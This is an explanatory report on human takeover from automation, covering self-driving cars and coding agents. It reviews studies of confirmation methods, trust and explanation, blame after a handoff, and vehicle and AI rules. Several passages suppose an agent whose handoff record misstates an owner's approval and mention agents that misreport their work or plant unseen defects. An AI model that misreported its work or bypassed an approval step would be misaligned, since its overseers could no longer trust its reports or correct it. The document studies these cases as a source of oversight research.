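The drivers found both checklist methods more demanding and less usable than open questions or the countdown. They mostly complained about having to prove that they had taken in each item, and rarely about the information itself. When pairs could hand over however they liked, nobody chose read-back, either before or after trying the four methods. But practice with the methods did reduce the share of free handoffs that were just "ready" and "OK", from 85% to 30%.

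Guided questions seem the best way to make a driver look at the road, but they led to more sideways movement in the first five seconds than read-back or open questions did. Clark and colleagues suggest this was because drivers had been looking around for the answers. A car that asks such questions should therefore let the driver finish answering before it hands over the steering.

People liked open questions because they could ask for what they needed. But as noted earlier, operators won't ask about something they don't suspect. Clark and colleagues recommend giving the crucial information first, letting the driver ask for more, and finding a less irritating way to confirm the information. A single check at the end would probably annoy people less than one after every item.

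The experiment didn't measure whether any method improved situation awareness. The incoming drivers had also been driving a minute earlier and could watch the road in between, so they had much less to catch up on than someone who has spent an hour playing a game. Read-back might help that person more.

The reply doesn't have to be spoken. In another experiment by Clark, Stanton and Revell, drivers tended to look at the display that matched what a voice was telling them. A cabin camera could check for that look, but the look wouldn't prove that they understood what they saw, and neither would the glance from the driver watching a film.

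### What people know after reviewing an agent's work

Someone who supervises a coding agent usually has many chances to follow its work, because the agent shows each change and summarises what it did. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how much people learn this way in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their files, showed them each change to accept or reject, and summarised its work. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

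The students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately. The researchers then quizzed everyone on their own code, which the students could no longer see except for short extracts in some questions.

| Question | Average score with agent | Average score with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
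| What is this extract for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this extract changed? | 74% | 75% |

The second row is the most striking, because guessing would score 50%. The agent's users could barely recognise code they had submitted minutes earlier. They did about as well as the others at predicting the effect of a change, perhaps because those questions were easy or the users understood how the game behaved without knowing the code.

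Everyone then had 20 minutes to add three features with only the chatbot to help, which is fairly close to taking over from an agent that has stopped. The two groups did about equally well. In the study's statistical model, the agent's users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. The model relies on correlations, so these figures are rough. They suggest that an agent's good work can hide how poorly prepared its operator is, at least until the operator has to understand the code to change it.

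Students who reviewed changes more carefully tended to understand the code better. Those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the quiz, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by simply sending the next prompt. But each group had only six or seven students, the careful reviewers knew more to begin with, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. Asking for explanations didn't obviously help. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, though they may have asked because they were already confused.

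The students had no reason to study the code, because nobody had told them to expect a quiz or a second task. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is far behind the models of late 2026. An experienced engineer might also learn more from the same summaries. Still, the engineer with the half-finished migration probably didn't expect to take it over either. A team shouldn't assume that someone understands an agent's work because they approved each step of it.

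### Testing the receiver before the transfer

If approval proves little, a team could test the person about to take over. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose this in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*. Their pattern, "distributed expertise with tested handover", is mainly for organisations in which no one person understands a whole AI-supported system.

Before taking over responsibility, the receiving group has to explain what the work covers, apply what it knows to a problem, find the right specialists and identify what is still unresolved. The team records any gaps, gets them clarified and updates the shared records. It repeats the test when people leave or the assumptions change. Authorising the transfer remains a separate decision, even if the group passes.

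Zhu and colleagues looked for existing products that do something similar. Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce all have customer-service agents that can pass a conversation to a person together with its history or a summary. None of the documentation they cite describes testing whether that person has understood it.

In the migration, a colleague could test the engineer's understanding in a few minutes by asking, with the handoff record closed, what to do if the owner approves the switch tomorrow morning. An engineer who understands the job will say that the copy must first be brought up to date and the 620 missing records added, while one who has only memorised "wait for approval" will answer "run the switch". The question tests understanding because the engineer has to combine several facts to answer it, whereas "Has the owner approved the switch?" only requires them to remember one.

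Nobody has yet validated the pattern. Zhu and colleagues examined their approach through two invented cases that they assessed themselves, and they warn that this leaves room for confirmation bias. They also accept that a successful read-back doesn't prove full understanding, that testing takes specialists' time, and that records of each person's competence can become intrusive. The basic idea is sensible, but no evidence so far shows that it prevents mistakes or that teams would keep doing it.

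### What confirmation costs

The pilots' exchange has 15 words and takes 6 s at a normal speaking pace, which is longer than the whole handoff in a car with a time budget of 5 s. With a budget of 15 s, the roadworks message and an average takeover leave 6.7 s. Asking "Which lane is open?" and hearing "left" would use at least 2 s of that and cut into the 6 s buffer. With 30 s, 14 s are left and the question fits easily.

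Confirmation can add almost no time when people are already talking. In the 2014 hospital study, a spoken handoff took 2.4 minutes per patient before I-PASS and 2.5 minutes after.

Habit is harder to deal with than time. In the programming experiment, students responded to the agent's changes by clicking "Accept All" about half the time, and approved them file by file only 14% of the time. Someone who has clicked "acknowledge" 50 times without consequence will probably click it the 51st time without reading. Making people type an answer doesn't solve this if they can paste it from the record. It is better to ask rarely, and to ask questions that people can answer only by thinking about the job.

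| Handoff | Suitable confirmation |
|---|---|
| Car with 5 s | The driver's own steering or braking, then a tone to confirm that they have control |
| Car with 30 s | A button press and one question about the open lane |
| Agent asks which of two file names to use | The choice itself |
| Agent hands back the migration | Acceptance of the job, then a question about the switch before anyone can run it |

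The designer can skip the restatement when a mistake would be easy to undo, as with the file name. Restating also adds little when the operator started the handoff and has just said why. In an emergency, the person who sees the danger should take control first and talk afterwards. SPHAIR's rules let the pilot in command take control at any time by saying "my controls".

A question is also pointless if a wrong answer wouldn't change what the system does. When the car is five seconds from the cones, it has to hand over control or stop, regardless of how the driver answers. In the migration, by contrast, the deployment tool can block the switch until the engineer has answered correctly and the owner's approval is on file.

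## Testing whether an explanation helps

A team testing whether the message "Right lane closed" helps drivers first has to decide what counts as help. Drivers might take over faster or more steadily, or they might just like the message, and these outcomes often don't occur together.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | How researchers take it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Seconds from the request to the first deliberate input | Whether the input was the right one |
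| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value of distance ÷ closing speed during the manoeuvre | Danger from anything other than the object measured |
| Smoothness of control | Hardest braking, largest steering angle | Whether the driver had to brake or steer that hard |
| Situation awareness | Freeze the simulation and ask what is happening | Whether the person can act on what they know |
| Comprehension | Questions after the event | Whether the person understood in time |
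| Workload | Ratings of effort and time pressure | People who find the task easy because they missed the hazard |
| Preference and trust | Ratings and rankings | Whether the system deserves them |

Suppose a driver approaches the cones at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and leaves the closed lane 56 m before them. The minimum time to collision with the cones is 56 ÷ 27.8 = 2.0 s. A driver who has slowed to 15 m/s by the same point has 3.7 s. But the time to collision with the cones won't show whether the second driver then pulls out in front of a lorry.

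Takeover time also misses some of the danger because it ends when the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 s after switch-off.

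This means that an experiment should keep recording for some time after the driver has control. It doesn't show that the drivers made matters worse, since a car closing on another will keep closing until someone brakes hard enough.

### When the measures disagree

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) compared ten measures of the same 466 takeovers. The set-up matched that of the 57-driver time-budget experiment described earlier.

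The researchers examined how each measure relates to situation awareness and to spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can handle and what the task demands. They estimated awareness and spare capacity from questionnaires and eye movements. They first trained a model to predict each measure from the driver's age, experience, driving style and similar characteristics. Then they added awareness or spare capacity as an input and checked how much the prediction error fell.

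| Measure | Fall in error with awareness | Fall in error with spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9% | not significant |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | not significant |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| Perceived risk | 13% | 26% |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 16% | 37% |
| Hardest braking | not significant | 13% |
| Minimum time to collision | not significant | not significant |

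Awareness mostly helped to predict quick reactions, while spare capacity better predicted how drivers handled the car afterwards. Drivers with less spare capacity braked and steered more sharply. An explanation that improves awareness might lead drivers to press the button sooner without improving their driving. It might even use up capacity they need if they have to listen to it while steering. Researchers who timed only the button press would count that explanation as a success.

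Satisfaction is a particularly poor guide to safety. The most satisfied drivers tended to be confident and comfortable with risk, and to spend little time checking their mirrors.

Drivers rated both their capability and their satisfaction after each takeover, so the large figure for satisfaction may only show that one self-assessment predicted another. The models also show only correlations, and the experiment did not compare different explanations. Neither awareness nor spare capacity improved the prediction of minimum time to collision, the measure most directly related to a crash.

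People who oversee agents can also feel better informed without making better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects that no visible check caught. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects. Many did check the work, but their checks were too general to find them.

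### Testing calibration instead of trust

A questionnaire can show that an explanation raised trust, but not whether the system deserved it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust as a single overall rating. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the typical test of calibration is to vary how trustworthy the system is and measure how much people rely on it. Each decision then falls into one of four cells:

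| | Operator relies on the system | Operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that this table has a weakness, because a person who would have made the same decision anyway counts as relying on the system. Most of the 22 studies they reviewed therefore had people decide first, then see the advice and decide again. A driver with five seconds to respond doesn't have time to decide twice, though an engineer does.

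Suppose engineers receive 100 handoff records, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain a serious error. For each record, they can follow it or stop and investigate. The invented numbers below show what might happen if the agent adds a fluent explanation of why its work is correct.

| | Sound records followed, of 80 | Faulty records followed, of 20 | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 64 | 6 | 64 + 14 = 78 |
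| Record with explanation | 68 | 16 | 68 + 4 = 72 |

With the explanation, the engineers follow 84 records instead of 70 and would probably report more trust, but they make six fewer right decisions. They also barely distinguish sound records from faulty ones, following 85% of the sound records and 80% of the faulty ones, compared with 80% and 30% without the explanation. If following a faulty record costs ten times as much as an unnecessary investigation, the total cost rises from 16 + 60 = 76 to 12 + 160 = 172.

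The share of right decisions can hide this problem when errors are rare. If 95 of the 100 records were sound, and the engineers judged sound and faulty records correctly at the same rates as before, the explanation would raise the number of right decisions from 79.5 to 81.75. It improves this score whenever more than 91% of records are sound, even though it makes the engineers much worse at catching errors. Testers should therefore include plenty of faulty cases and report the results for sound and faulty cases separately.

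Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment much like this. They showed people difficult science and maths problems, each with an AI's answer, and half the answers were right. They paid them a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

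| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The one-sided argument persuaded people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Their judgements still became slightly more accurate overall, so the result is milder than the invented one. Only the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so a fall from 53% to 47% could easily be chance.

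Some explanations seem to help people judge when to rely on an AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%. This is some support for linking each claim in a handoff record to the log.

Drivers may not have time to use such evidence. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) scored drivers' responses to a car's suggestions by how much people thought they stood to gain or lose, weighted by how often the car was right. Drivers made close to the best possible decisions when they had more than 3.5 seconds. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested.

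### Why a test needs a meaningless explanation

An explanation can also affect people merely by being there. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people received explanations as pictures, rules or ordinary language. Every format raised trust compared with no explanation, and the formats did not differ significantly. The comparison can't show whether people trusted the system more because of what they learned or simply because they received an explanation.

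A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but adds no useful information. Comparing it with a real explanation can separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that very few studies include a placebic explanation, and that in some of those that did, it also raised trust in the system or agreement with it.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on explanations of energy forecasts, one of which used placebic text as a comparison. The real explanations did not improve accuracy in any of them. They did raise confidence, and the placebo comparison indicated that this was due to the presence of text, regardless of its content. However, language models stood in for human readers, so the result is only a warning about what might happen with people.

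False explanations are also a useful control. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) had 232 people judge a simulated self-driving car in *What Did My Car Say?* When the car's explanations contained errors, people rated its driving ability lower, although the driving was identical. They evidently compared the explanations with what they saw on the road to some extent. A driver who was playing a game when asked to take over may not have time to do that.

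### How trust changes during a drive

*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured trust repeatedly on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris while a simulated car drove them along a motorway. Average trust was 5.5 before the first takeover request, 5.3 just after it and 5.5 again a little later. For 16 of the participants, the car then malfunctioned, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, then recovered to 5.7 after another stretch without errors. Trust did not recover after a second takeover request near the end, but Kraus et al. measured it only once more.

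The second experiment tested whether advance information could prevent the fall in trust. Some of the 47 participants learned beforehand that reflections could cause sensor errors, and experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car malfunctioned on the main drive, their trust fell by only 0.08 points, compared with 0.47 among people without this preparation.

The evidence that transparency prevents the decline is weaker than Kraus et al.'s conclusion suggests. The two groups had only 12 and 11 people. The fall and recovery were statistically significant in one group but not the other, which doesn't establish that the groups differed. The prepared group had both information and practice, so either could have been responsible for any difference.

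The experiment also can't show whether steady trust was good. Everyone's trust ended fairly high, including that of people whose car had just broken down within a 23-mile drive. If a real car failed that often, its driver should probably trust it less. Kraus et al. measured only reported trust, which can differ from behaviour. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues showed 42 people videos of takeovers by systems that were right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Reported trust quickly followed the system's accuracy, but trust measured from behaviour also depended on whether people initially trusted the system too much or too little.

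### How many people a test needs

Suppose that drivers fail 10% of takeovers after a plain request, and a team hopes that an explanation will reduce this to 5%. A failure might mean a collision, leaving the road or doing nothing before time runs out. The team accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting the improvement if it is real. If each driver does one takeover, each group needs

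*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430 people.

With 20 people per group, the team would expect two failures without the explanation and one with it. Even if the explanation halved the failure rate, the group that heard it would have a 39% chance of at least as many failures as the other group. A study this size can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in the failure rate from 50% to about 12%. Matsuo and colleagues found a nearly as large fall in collisions among drivers who had heard the full reasons.

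A lack of crashes in a small study is weak evidence of safety. If 57 drivers each take over once and nobody crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 5%.

Repeated takeovers by the same person provide less information than takeovers by different people, because a careful driver tends to be careful every time. If each person does *m* takeovers and results from the same person have a correlation of *r*, the team needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many takeovers as it would if each came from a different person. With eight takeovers each and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.1 times as many, or about 170 people per group.

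Researchers often measure minimum time to collision instead of counting crashes because it requires fewer participants. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people per group. But the researchers then have to assume that a longer minimum time to collision means fewer crashes.

### Simulators, students and first encounters

In a simulator, researchers can show every driver the same roadworks and give false messages without endangering anyone, but the drivers know they can't get hurt. On real roads the danger is genuine, but no two hazards are identical, and drivers often take over without a request, so there is no obvious moment to start timing. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering in Wang and Zhou's recordings, drivers had begun to intervene before the assistance switched off.

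Participants often differ from the people who will use the system. Kraus et al. recruited at a university, and the average ages in their experiments were 24 and 27. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested 16 people aged 21 to 31. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Liang and colleagues included drivers as old as 72 but accepted only people who could drive without glasses, which excludes many older drivers.

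Participants in experiments also know that a handoff is coming. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people practised first, and each of the nine requests came 30 to 60 s after the drive began. A customer might use the system for months before getting a first request. Researchers should therefore analyse each person's first takeover separately, and bring some people back weeks later to see whether they still remember what the message means.

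### A test plan for the car and the migration

| | Car at the roadworks, 5 s | Half-finished migration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Licensed drivers of all ages, including people who wear glasses | Working engineers who didn't watch the agent |
| No explanation | "Take over!" | Files and logs only |
| Explanation to test | "Take over! Right lane closed." | Full handoff record |
| Irrelevant explanation | "Take over! Automation is ending." | Equally long text about how migrations work |
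| False explanation | "Take over! Left lane closed." | Record that wrongly says the owner approved the switch |
| Main outcome | Failed takeovers | Switches run without approval or with customer records missing |
| Other measures | Takeover time, time to collision with every nearby vehicle, workload, trust | Time to a correct decision, comprehension, workload, trust |

Few teams can put 1,700 people in a simulator, enough for four groups of 430. A smaller study could use harder roadworks so that more drivers fail. If 40% fail without the explanation and 20% fail with it, about 80 people per group are enough for each comparison. The result would then apply to difficult takeovers, which are probably where an explanation matters most.

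A test of calibration also has to include events where the car is wrong. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) used eight takeover events per person. In one group, every takeover request was justified. In another, the second, third, fifth and sixth requests were false alarms, and in a third, the car missed the hazard at those events. Adding explanations to this design would show whether drivers still brake when the car gives no warning, and whether they avoid swerving for a hazard that isn't there.

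For the migration, the team can borrow the method that KC and Budathoki used with agents. The team would stop the job at fixed points and give each engineer an identical copy of it, with nothing to block the forbidden switch. Some records should contain less obvious errors, such as a test that was run on the wrong table, because people easily notice visible failures. The engineers should do the work before they answer any questions, since a question like "Who has to approve the switch?" would reveal that the switch needs approval. As in the study by Balepur and colleagues, they should finish the job without the agent's help. The team should score the records as well as the engineers' actions, because an engineer can act safely despite a bad record.

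Before collecting data, the team should write down which outcome will decide whether the explanation helps. If the real explanation does no better than the irrelevant one, its content isn't helping. If the false explanation causes many more failures than no explanation, the team knows how accurate its messages must be before release.

The team should also report results for the slowest operators separately, using the 95th percentile of takeover time and the share of drivers who had done nothing after five seconds. An explanation could improve the average by speeding up most drivers, even if a few wait for the message to finish before taking over. The slowest 5% is one driver in a group of 20 and about 21 drivers in a group of 430. For the engineers, the equivalent measure is the share who still haven't found the missing approval after, say, half an hour.

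## Who is responsible after the handoff, and what the rules require

Suppose an engineer reads the agent's handoff record and runs the unapproved switch. If tests had shown that half of engineers make this mistake with the same record, the record's designers would seem to share the blame. But the engineer acted last, and the logs contain the exact time of that action.

### How operators absorb the blame

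*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a headline. After the Air France 447 crash, American news reports also focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed probes and had begun replacing them.

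Certification can make this worse. Under the standards Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has not malfunctioned, so only the pilot is left to blame.

Her example from the road is less clear-cut. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charging the safety driver. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. But the driver had been looking down shortly before the crash, possibly at a video, and she could have braked. Her control was limited mainly because it is hard to keep watching a car that nearly always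 drives itself.

Elish also gives a counterexample, in which the press blamed the computer. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Investigators had spent months on the accidents by the time they became public, and the technicians could not have known about the fault unless patients complained of pain.

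A handoff warning therefore takes away the operator's excuse of not knowing, even if it came too late to use. A car that announces "Right lane closed" one second before reaching the cones hardly helps its driver, but its maker can now show that it gave a warning.

Elish chose a few famous accidents and wrote about public perceptions, not legal liability, so her argument doesn't show how often operators take undeserved blame. Investigators of the Air France 447 and Asiana crashes criticised the aircraft's design or documentation as well as the crew. Operators are more likely to take all the blame in the first days after an accident, before anyone has examined the system.

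### What moves along with the task

In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2020) use "handoff" more broadly. They compare a system before and after a function moves from one kind of actor to another, such as from a person to software. Even if the new version seems to do the same job, the move can change who is responsible and which values the system protects. On this view, an important handoff in a Level 3 car happens years before any takeover request, when designers decide that the car will drive and the person will be the fallback.

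Suppose a database administrator used to do a company's migrations and always phoned the database's owner before a switch. The company gives the work to an agent, and nobody notices that the phone call was part of the job. Whoever happens to read the handoff record now has to protect the customers' data, perhaps without knowing it.

Mulligan and Nissenbaum also consider how one part of a system acts on another. A deployment tool that blocks the switch physically prevents the mistake, while a sentence in the record can only inform the engineer. A team that relies on the sentence gives the engineer more responsibility and should have a reason for doing so.

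### When a warned operator is fairly responsible

Many operators are warned and able to act, which counts against both arguments. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the way people can. A driver who understands a Level 3 car, hears a clear request to take over with 30 seconds to spare and carries on playing a game can't reasonably blame a lack of explanation.

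Philosophers usually hold people responsible only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. An explanation can give the operator that knowledge but not control. For the operator to be responsible after the handoff, the explanation has to describe the danger accurately while they can still respond, and they have to understand it. They also need to know that the job is now theirs and have the skill and authority to do it.

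The engineer who receives the good migration record meets these conditions, so if they run the switch anyway, the mistake is largely theirs. The bad record gives the engineer just as much control but describes the approval as a formality, so its designers share the responsibility. The engineer may still be partly at fault if the company had taught them never to treat approvals as formalities.

People can also be responsible for making themselves unable to respond. This applies to a driver who climbs into the back seat, but not to one who plays a game that the car allows.

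Elish doesn't claim that blaming an operator is always unfair, so the reply doesn't answer her argument. Several people can be fully responsible for the same accident. A company whose agents regularly misreport their work is still responsible when an engineer ignores a clear prohibition. If the investigation stops at the engineer, the next engineer will be working with the same unreliable agent.

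### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the technical rules for automated lane-keeping systems, including those in the first Level 3 cars on sale. It originally limited them to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation lists road construction, bad weather and missing lane markings as unplanned events.

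The car keeps driving after the takeover demand, though it may slow down. If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 s after the demand, but it can start sooner after a severe failure. The car normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre.

At 100 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down travels 278 m in those 10 s. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes another 27.8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 97 m, so the car has to detect the roadworks about 375 m ahead. If it detects the cones later than that, it must slow down during the 10 s or make an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation allows for emergencies in which braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision. At 100 km/h, stopping at that rate takes 77 m, so a car that detects a barrier 100 m away should still be able to stop without the driver. The Xiaomi driver, in a Level 2 car, did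 not have this protection.

The demand has to begin with a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Within 4 s it must become more insistent and include vibration, unless the car is stationary. The display must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The car has to suspend any game or film on its own screens as soon as it issues the demand, and operate the wipers, demister and lights so that the driver can see. If the driver grips the wheel during a demand, the car has to confirm that they are attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze, before the grip can end the automation.

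None of this requires the car to tell the driver why it is handing over control. A manufacturer may add explanatory text to the picture, but a car that only tells the driver to take the wheel complies. However, the car's data storage must log the cause of each demand for investigators, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. "Unplanned event" would not help a driver choose a lane, but it seems odd to require even this rough explanation for investigators while leaving the driver's explanation optional.

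### The driver's immunity in UK law

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a person is the "user-in-charge" while the car's authorised automation is on and they are in a position to take control but are not doing so. Part 2, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives. If it speeds through the roadworks, for example, the user-in-charge has not committed a speeding offence.

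A transition demand starts a "transition period", and the user must assume control by the time it ends. If the car issued the demand in accordance with its authorisation requirements, the user has no immunity for offences that take place after the period has ended, though a prosecutor still has to prove the offence. The user loses immunity even if they are still working out which lane is open when the period ends, and whether or not they understood why the car issued the demand.

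The Act also covers drivers who take over just as something goes wrong. Suppose the car heads for the cones, the driver grabs the wheel, and the car hits a road worker. The driver is liable for what the car did before they took control only if their own driving also contributed and fell below the standard of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". A court could presumably treat a misleading message as part of those circumstances. If the message was "Right lane closed" when the left lane was closed, a careful driver might well have moved left.

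The Act's definition of a transition demand doesn't include a reason for the demand. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for signals and timing to the authorisation rules, where a regulator could also require an explanation. The Act became law in May 2024, but its section defining the user-in-charge did not take effect immediately, and the official online text still carries a warning that some provisions are not in force.

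### The global rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, including those in cars that never need a driver. The rules are meant to strengthen trust and prevent countries from making incompatible ones, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The rules come in two forms. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect as countries write it into their own law. UN Regulation No. 185 would let countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, but the United Nations (2026) described it as a draft in a notice of 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so its status will not be settled until the end of January 2027. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT,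 already describes both regulations as formally adopted.

Regulation 157 specifies timings and signals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the new rules put less weight on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management and the monitoring of cars on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The new approach could suit handoff explanations, because a manufacturer could include evidence that drivers understand its messages. It also gives the manufacturer more freedom to decide what counts as evidence.

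For cars that need a fallback driver, AUTOCRYPT writes that the system must verify the person's readiness before it transfers control, and must bring the car to a safer state if they don't respond. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs says the car should continuously give the user enough information to take over, for example through ambient lighting, warning lights or a change in the dashboard's colour. It also says the car can judge readiness by checking that the user has looked at one or more relevant areas, such as the windscreen or a mirror.

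As they stand, the drafting papers support a requirement for adequate signals better than a requirement for reasons. The summaries don't mention a duty to explain why the car is handing over, and a coloured dashboard can only show that something has changed. However, "enough information to take over" could include the reason for a handoff, especially when the driver can't see the hazard.

Two of the proposals affect how manufacturers would test those signals. One calls for test participants who reflect the car's expected users, not just engineers, and encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants. The other, which covers tests of how the car falls back when it can't continue, removes references to user numbers and sample-size calculations. A manufacturer might have to defend its choice of participants more carefully for some tests than for others.

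### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess eligibility for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to use a stop button or something similar to halt the system in a safe state.

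The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers must be able to remain aware of this tendency, which is more demanding than requiring a stop button. The people who accepted wrong answers in the trust experiments presumably knew how to reject them.

Article 14 mostly covers a person's decision to step in. It doesn't specify what information a system must give that person when the system itself stops, so it requires neither a takeover request nor a stated reason. But a person can hardly interpret an output or decide whether to reverse it without knowing what the system has done. If a handoff record omitted a failed step, the provider could have difficulty showing that oversight was effective.

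These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. The migration agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, since moving customer records is not one of the listed uses.

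### What developers ask of their own models

For most software agents, the most specific rules about handoffs are those that developers write for their own models. These rules describe intended behaviour and give the engineer no legal rights.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should not undermine people's ability to stop or correct it. Claude may object, but it may not resist by deceiving people or sabotaging the work. If it can't find a way to do a task as specified, it should report that instead of getting around a safeguard. The constitution also says the best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action.

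One of its rules applies closely to the migration. If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone gave approval, not as the approval itself. When Claude writes instructions for other agents, it should make any relevant approvals easy to verify. A handoff record that called the owner's approval a formality would clearly fail to do this.

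OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on limits set in advance. Before an agent works on its own, it and the user should agree on the scope of the job, including which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for approval. The scope must also include a time or condition at which the agent stops unless the user renews the scope. The agent should be open about its actions, particularly those the user might not expect.

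Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026 and had not yet used it in training. It intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

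All three companies want a model to stop when continuing would mean breaking a rule or evading human control. OpenAI has the user set many of the boundaries before work begins, while Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement during the job, and Microsoft settles the conflict with a fixed order of priorities. Boundaries agreed in advance are easier to check for an engineer who is away all morning, but they won't cover a problem nobody foresaw, such as the billing system's use of the old database.

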